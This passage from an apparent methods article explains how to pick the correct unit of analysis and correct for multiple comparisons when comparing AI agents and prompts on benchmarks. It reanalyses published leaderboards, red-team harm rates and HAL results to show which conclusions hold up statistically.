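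More data reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Chandrahas reanalysed published scores for nine models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant after a correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, though each would have been significant without it. Only average scores were available, so the reanalysis could not pair the models' answers. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

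Holm's method is stricter than necessary when prompts are tested on the same tasks and tend to succeed or fail together. For 30 or more items, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method, which accounts for this correlation by resampling the tasks for all prompts at once and recording how large the biggest apparent advantage would be by chance.

Corrections like these address whether a winning prompt is really better. They don't correct its inflated score. For that, the team needs tasks that played no part in the choice:

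1. Set some tasks aside before writing any prompts, keeping all the tasks from one template, or from one repository if the claim covers new repositories, on the same side of the split.
2. Compare the candidate prompts on the remaining tasks and choose one.
3. Run the winner and the current prompt once through the reserved tasks, or a number of times fixed in advance, and apply one paired test to the task differences.

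The final test on the reserved tasks needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it makes only one. Rerunning the old tasks would not remove the selection bias. If ten prompts are equally good in general and the prompt-by-task interaction variance is 0.03, the prompt that best suits a particular set of 50 tasks will score about 3.8 points above its true average on them, even with unlimited runs. Reserved tasks stop being a fair test if the team keeps revising the prompt until it passes.

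A team with only 50 tasks may not be able to spare 25 of them. It can instead use all 50 and correct for the number of prompts compared, but it should report that the winner's measured advantage is too high.

The final table often shows only some of the alternatives. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated a study of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the result ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a robustness check. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to register their main test in advance and disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing it. Researchers can still explore, and readers can tell a planned test from the best of many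 attempts.

### From the claim to the test

The table assumes that separate runs start from clean environments and that outages affect both configurations equally.

| Claim and design | Unit of analysis | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B on these exact tasks; repeated runs of each | Run, within its task | Shuffle runs between A and B within each task |
| A beats B on new tasks; both attempt the same tasks | Task | Paired t-test on task averages; sign-flip test if there are few tasks |
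| A beats B on new tasks; each attempts different tasks | Task | Unpaired t-test on task averages |
| A beats B on new templates or passages | Template or passage | Paired test on group averages, or clustered standard errors with a small-sample correction |
| A beats B in new repositories | Repository | Paired test on repository averages if there are enough; otherwise separate results for each |
| A beats B across days; whole days alternate between them | Day | Unpaired t-test on daily averages |
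| One kind of prompt beats another; several prompts of each kind | Prompt | Test on prompt averages, or on differences between matched prompts |
| One optimiser beats another; several searches with each | Search | Test on the average score of each search's final prompt |
| The best of many prompts beats the current one | Reserved task | One paired test on tasks not used in the choice |

If each run has many checkpoints, the team should average them within the run before using any row. The row for kinds of prompt treats the tasks as fixed, so a claim about new prompts and new tasks together needs a mixed model with random effects for both, or Clark's combined test.

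A report of the comparison should then include:

- the claim, and the tasks, repositories or prompts it is meant to cover
- the numbers of tasks, runs per task and clusters, as Miller also recommends
- what counted as one observation, which test the team used and its degrees of freedom
- the difference between configurations with its confidence interval, as well as the two scores
- the number of passes for each configuration on each task, so that readers can try another analysis
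- how many configurations the team tried, and whether it developed any of them on the test tasks
- the model versions, dates and order of the runs
- the rule for leaving out failed runs, and how many each configuration lost

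## Does the right unit change published conclusions?

Correcting the unit of analysis can make a significant result inconclusive, or it can widen the interval without changing the conclusion. But many published comparisons of AI systems report no interval or test to correct.

### How often evaluations report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its 29 reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) cites another survey, in which the share of evaluation papers using statistical validation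 fell from 32.6% to 28.0%.

Papers on agent benchmarks often omit basic details of how the agents ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model, a gap they couldn't explain after an afternoon of reading. They scored twelve papers on how fully each described the benchmark version, scaffold, model settings, costs and failures. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four papers on older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. Only two of the twelve got full marks for model settings, which include the number of runs per task. The audit was a pilot with one auditor, and its scoring scheme has no field for uncertainty, so a paper could get full marks without reporting confidence intervals.

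By Hurlbert's definition, a paper without inferential statistics can't pseudoreplicate, so at most 16% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review could have done so. The actual share is unknown. Nobody seems to have published a count of pseudoreplicated studies in agent research, as Hurlbert did for ecology and Lazic did for neuroscience.

The closest evidence comes from red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures for frontier models. Only one result included exact figures for both the harmful outcomes and the total, and none of the disclosures reported how strongly the outcomes depended on one another. Readers can't check the unit of analysis in these disclosures, nor could they in 36% of the neuroscience papers that Lazic examined.

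A paper can report error bars that don't fit its claim. Bean and colleagues credit GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with reporting standard deviations over multiple runs. These standard deviations measure how much scores vary between runs, not how the models would compare on other problems.

### How strong a result has to be

Whether a correction matters depends on how far the result was from zero to begin with. Suppose a pooled test finds a difference of z standard errors, and the observations come in many clusters of size m. Correcting for the clusters divides z by the square root of the design effect, so the result stays significant only if

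z > 1.96 × √[1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

When two configurations attempt the same tasks, the relevant ICC is that of the paired differences, not of the scores. The table shows the smallest z that would survive:

| Observations per cluster | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC = 0.05 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| ICC = 0.3 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 10.9 |
| ICC = 0.7 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 16.4 |

The requirement is stricter with few clusters. With four, for example, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.18. Even with a multiplier of 1.96, Miller's largest ratio of clustered to naive standard errors, 3.05, would require a z of about 6.

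### A gain that survives

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load when a task calls for it. Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, ran agents on the same tasks with and without a skill and averaged six measures of performance, each from 0 to 1. Over 947 paired cases, the average score rose from 0.533 to 0.746. The cases came from 58 skills in four scaffolds, so the researchers calculated the interval for the gain in three ways:

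| Unit | Number of units | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Paired case | 947 | 0.1967 to 0.2301 |
| Skill | 58 | 0.1898 to 0.2350 |
| Combination of skill and scaffold | 177 | 0.1880 to 0.2385 |

Using skills rather than cases as the unit widens the interval by about a third. That implies a design effect of 1.8 and, with about 16 cases per skill, an ICC of only about 0.05. The average gain is 25 standard errors from zero when cases are treated as independent. It would still be about six standard errors from zero if every case for a given skill had shown exactly the same gain, so correlation within skills could not have overturned the conclusion.

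Resampling combinations gives a slightly wider interval than resampling skills, even though there are three times as many combinations. This is probably because gains vary widely between scaffolds. A resampled skill tends to include several scaffolds, so the mix of scaffolds stays more stable than when combinations are resampled.

The evidence is weaker for scaffolds outside the study. The average gain from skills was 0.36 in OpenCode, 0.29 in Claude Code, 0.13 in Codex and 0.09 in Terminus-2. A t-test on those four averages gives an interval from 0.01 to 0.42. Skills probably help in other scaffolds too, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

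The choice of measures also affected the estimate. One of the six measures checks whether the agent read the skill's instructions, which it can't do when the skill is missing. Counting only the two measures of correct outcomes lowers the gain from 0.213 to 0.180, a change twice the margin of error in the first row of the table.

### Rankings that don't survive

Neighbours on a leaderboard are usually much closer together. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, reanalysed results for 26 agents that had attempted each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 at least five times. When the analysis treated the tasks as a sample and clustered the runs by task, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbours were indistinguishable from noise. Messing also could not distinguish between any neighbouring models on this benchmark.

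The agents ranked fifth to thirteenth scored from 67% down to 62%. If the interaction and run-to-run variances are the same as in the earlier example, the difference between two agents has a standard error of 2.1 points on these 89 tasks and 3.4 points when generalizing to similar tasks. The fifth agent would then be significantly better than the thirteenth on the benchmark (p = 0.02), but not on similar tasks (p = 0.14).

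Some positions in a ranking can be firm while others are doubtful. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranks eight models by how reproducible their results are, then resamples the prompts thousands of times, using the same prompts for every model. The last model stayed last in 99% of the resamples and the seventh stayed seventh in 86%. The middle four kept their places in only 27% to 48%, and the top two in 68%. One of the top two had results for only three prompts, compared with 22 for the other. The data are therefore enough to tell which model is least reproducible, but not which is most reproducible.

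### Why single sweeps disagree

Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, with two prompting styles, and ran each combination three times. Of the twelve rankings based on a single run, ten put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs combined.

A ranking of eight models can easily count as unstable, because it contains 28 pairs and one near-tie is enough. The top two, Grok-4 and o3-mini, scored 79.7% and 77.5%, while single sweeps varied by 2 to 3 points. Running three sweeps instead of one changed none of the study's findings on statistical significance, because most of the other models were far behind Grok-4.

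The researchers conclude that averaging three sweeps makes the ranking stable. Their comparison can't show this, because they used the three-sweep ranking as the standard for judging the others. That ranking matches itself by definition, and it shares most of its data with an average of two sweeps. A fair test would compare the ranking from three sweeps with the ranking from another three.

Going from one sweep to three also reduced the reported standard error by only 5%. The study's average ICC of 0.68 implies a reduction of about 11% for claims about new problems and 42% for claims about the same problems.

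The study's published intervals are based on a sample size of 315 answers per setting instead of 105 problems. Grok-4's interval is 74.9% to 83.8%, but with an ICC of 0.77, which is typical of that model, it should be about 72% to 86%. The wider intervals don't change the order of the top two models, which the study already treats as tied. Claude Opus 4, in third place, is also still distinguishable from o3-mini, which scored about 14 points higher. That gap is 2.4 standard errors even in an unpaired comparison with the corrected standard errors.

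### Four flagged prompts

The unit can determine what a published rate measures. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and flagged four of the prompts. Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts that would be flagged. But users receive individual responses. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the published figures don't give the share of those responses that were harmful.

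If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, or 0.2% to 1.2% of the total. Dividing the four flagged prompts by 1,640 responses would give 0.2%, which is right only if each flagged prompt had exactly one harmful response. But Anthropic noted that one of the four prompts produced harmful responses in about half of its samples.

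Counting every harmful response would still leave the responses clustered by prompt. If all 20 responses to the flagged prompts were harmful, treating the 1,640 responses as independent would give an interval of about 0.7% to 1.9%. The correct interval would still be 0.33% to 3.09%, because the five responses to each prompt would be either all harmful or all harmless. The per-prompt rate is still useful for estimating how often someone who tries a prompt five times would get a harmful answer.

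The wrong unit can also make a model appear to meet a safety threshold. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. If the prompts instead come from templates with 25 versions each and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.9%. A developer could then no longer use the result to show that the harm rate is below 1%.

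Kaur also warns against counting a human red-teamer's individual attempts as separate trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial. A second trial would need a different person or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

### One run per task on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper that introduced HAL, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran most evaluations only once and without statistical validation. They say that some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model, which made it too expensive to repeat the runs and construct confidence intervals.

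For claims about new tasks, however, one run of each task is enough to calculate an interval for the paired difference between two agents.

The intervals would be wide. HAL uses a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. By Wang's approximation, two agents that each solve about half of these tasks must differ by about 14 points for the difference to be significant. On Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks, about 6 points would be enough. HAL can therefore distinguish strong agents from weak ones, which fits the high reliability that Hardy and colleagues found for its rankings of complete agents. It often can't distinguish agents ranked next to each other.

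This affects one of the paper's main findings. According to the abstract, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the figure in the detailed results, 21 of 36 comparisons, includes ties. If reasoning effort made no difference, slightly more than half the comparisons would come out lower or tied, because ties are counted. Even if more reasoning added 3 points every time, about 14 of 36 comparisons on 50-task benchmarks would show no gain. The result is good evidence against a large, consistent benefit, but not evidence that extra reasoning does harm. The 36 comparisons also involve only four pairs of model settings.

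Other findings are much firmer. On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost $1,577 to run and another $171, with scores two points apart. The accuracy gap could easily be noise, but the cost gap is too large for that, even if the $1,577 is double the true cost, an error Liu found in many HAL runs.

Kapoor and colleagues also conclude that general-purpose scaffolds are substantially less accurate than specialised ones. On the small SWE-bench set, the specialised scaffold won 11 of 12 comparisons. All 12 used the same 50 tasks, so the results are not independent. A few tasks that suited the specialised scaffold could have helped it win with nearly every model. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the specialised CORE-Agent won 9 of 12 comparisons.

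The paper tested only one general-purpose scaffold. The team later ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold that uses Claude Code, a coding agent not made for CORE-Bench. According to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the new scaffold drastically outperformed CORE-Agent, especially after the team corrected a few grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved.
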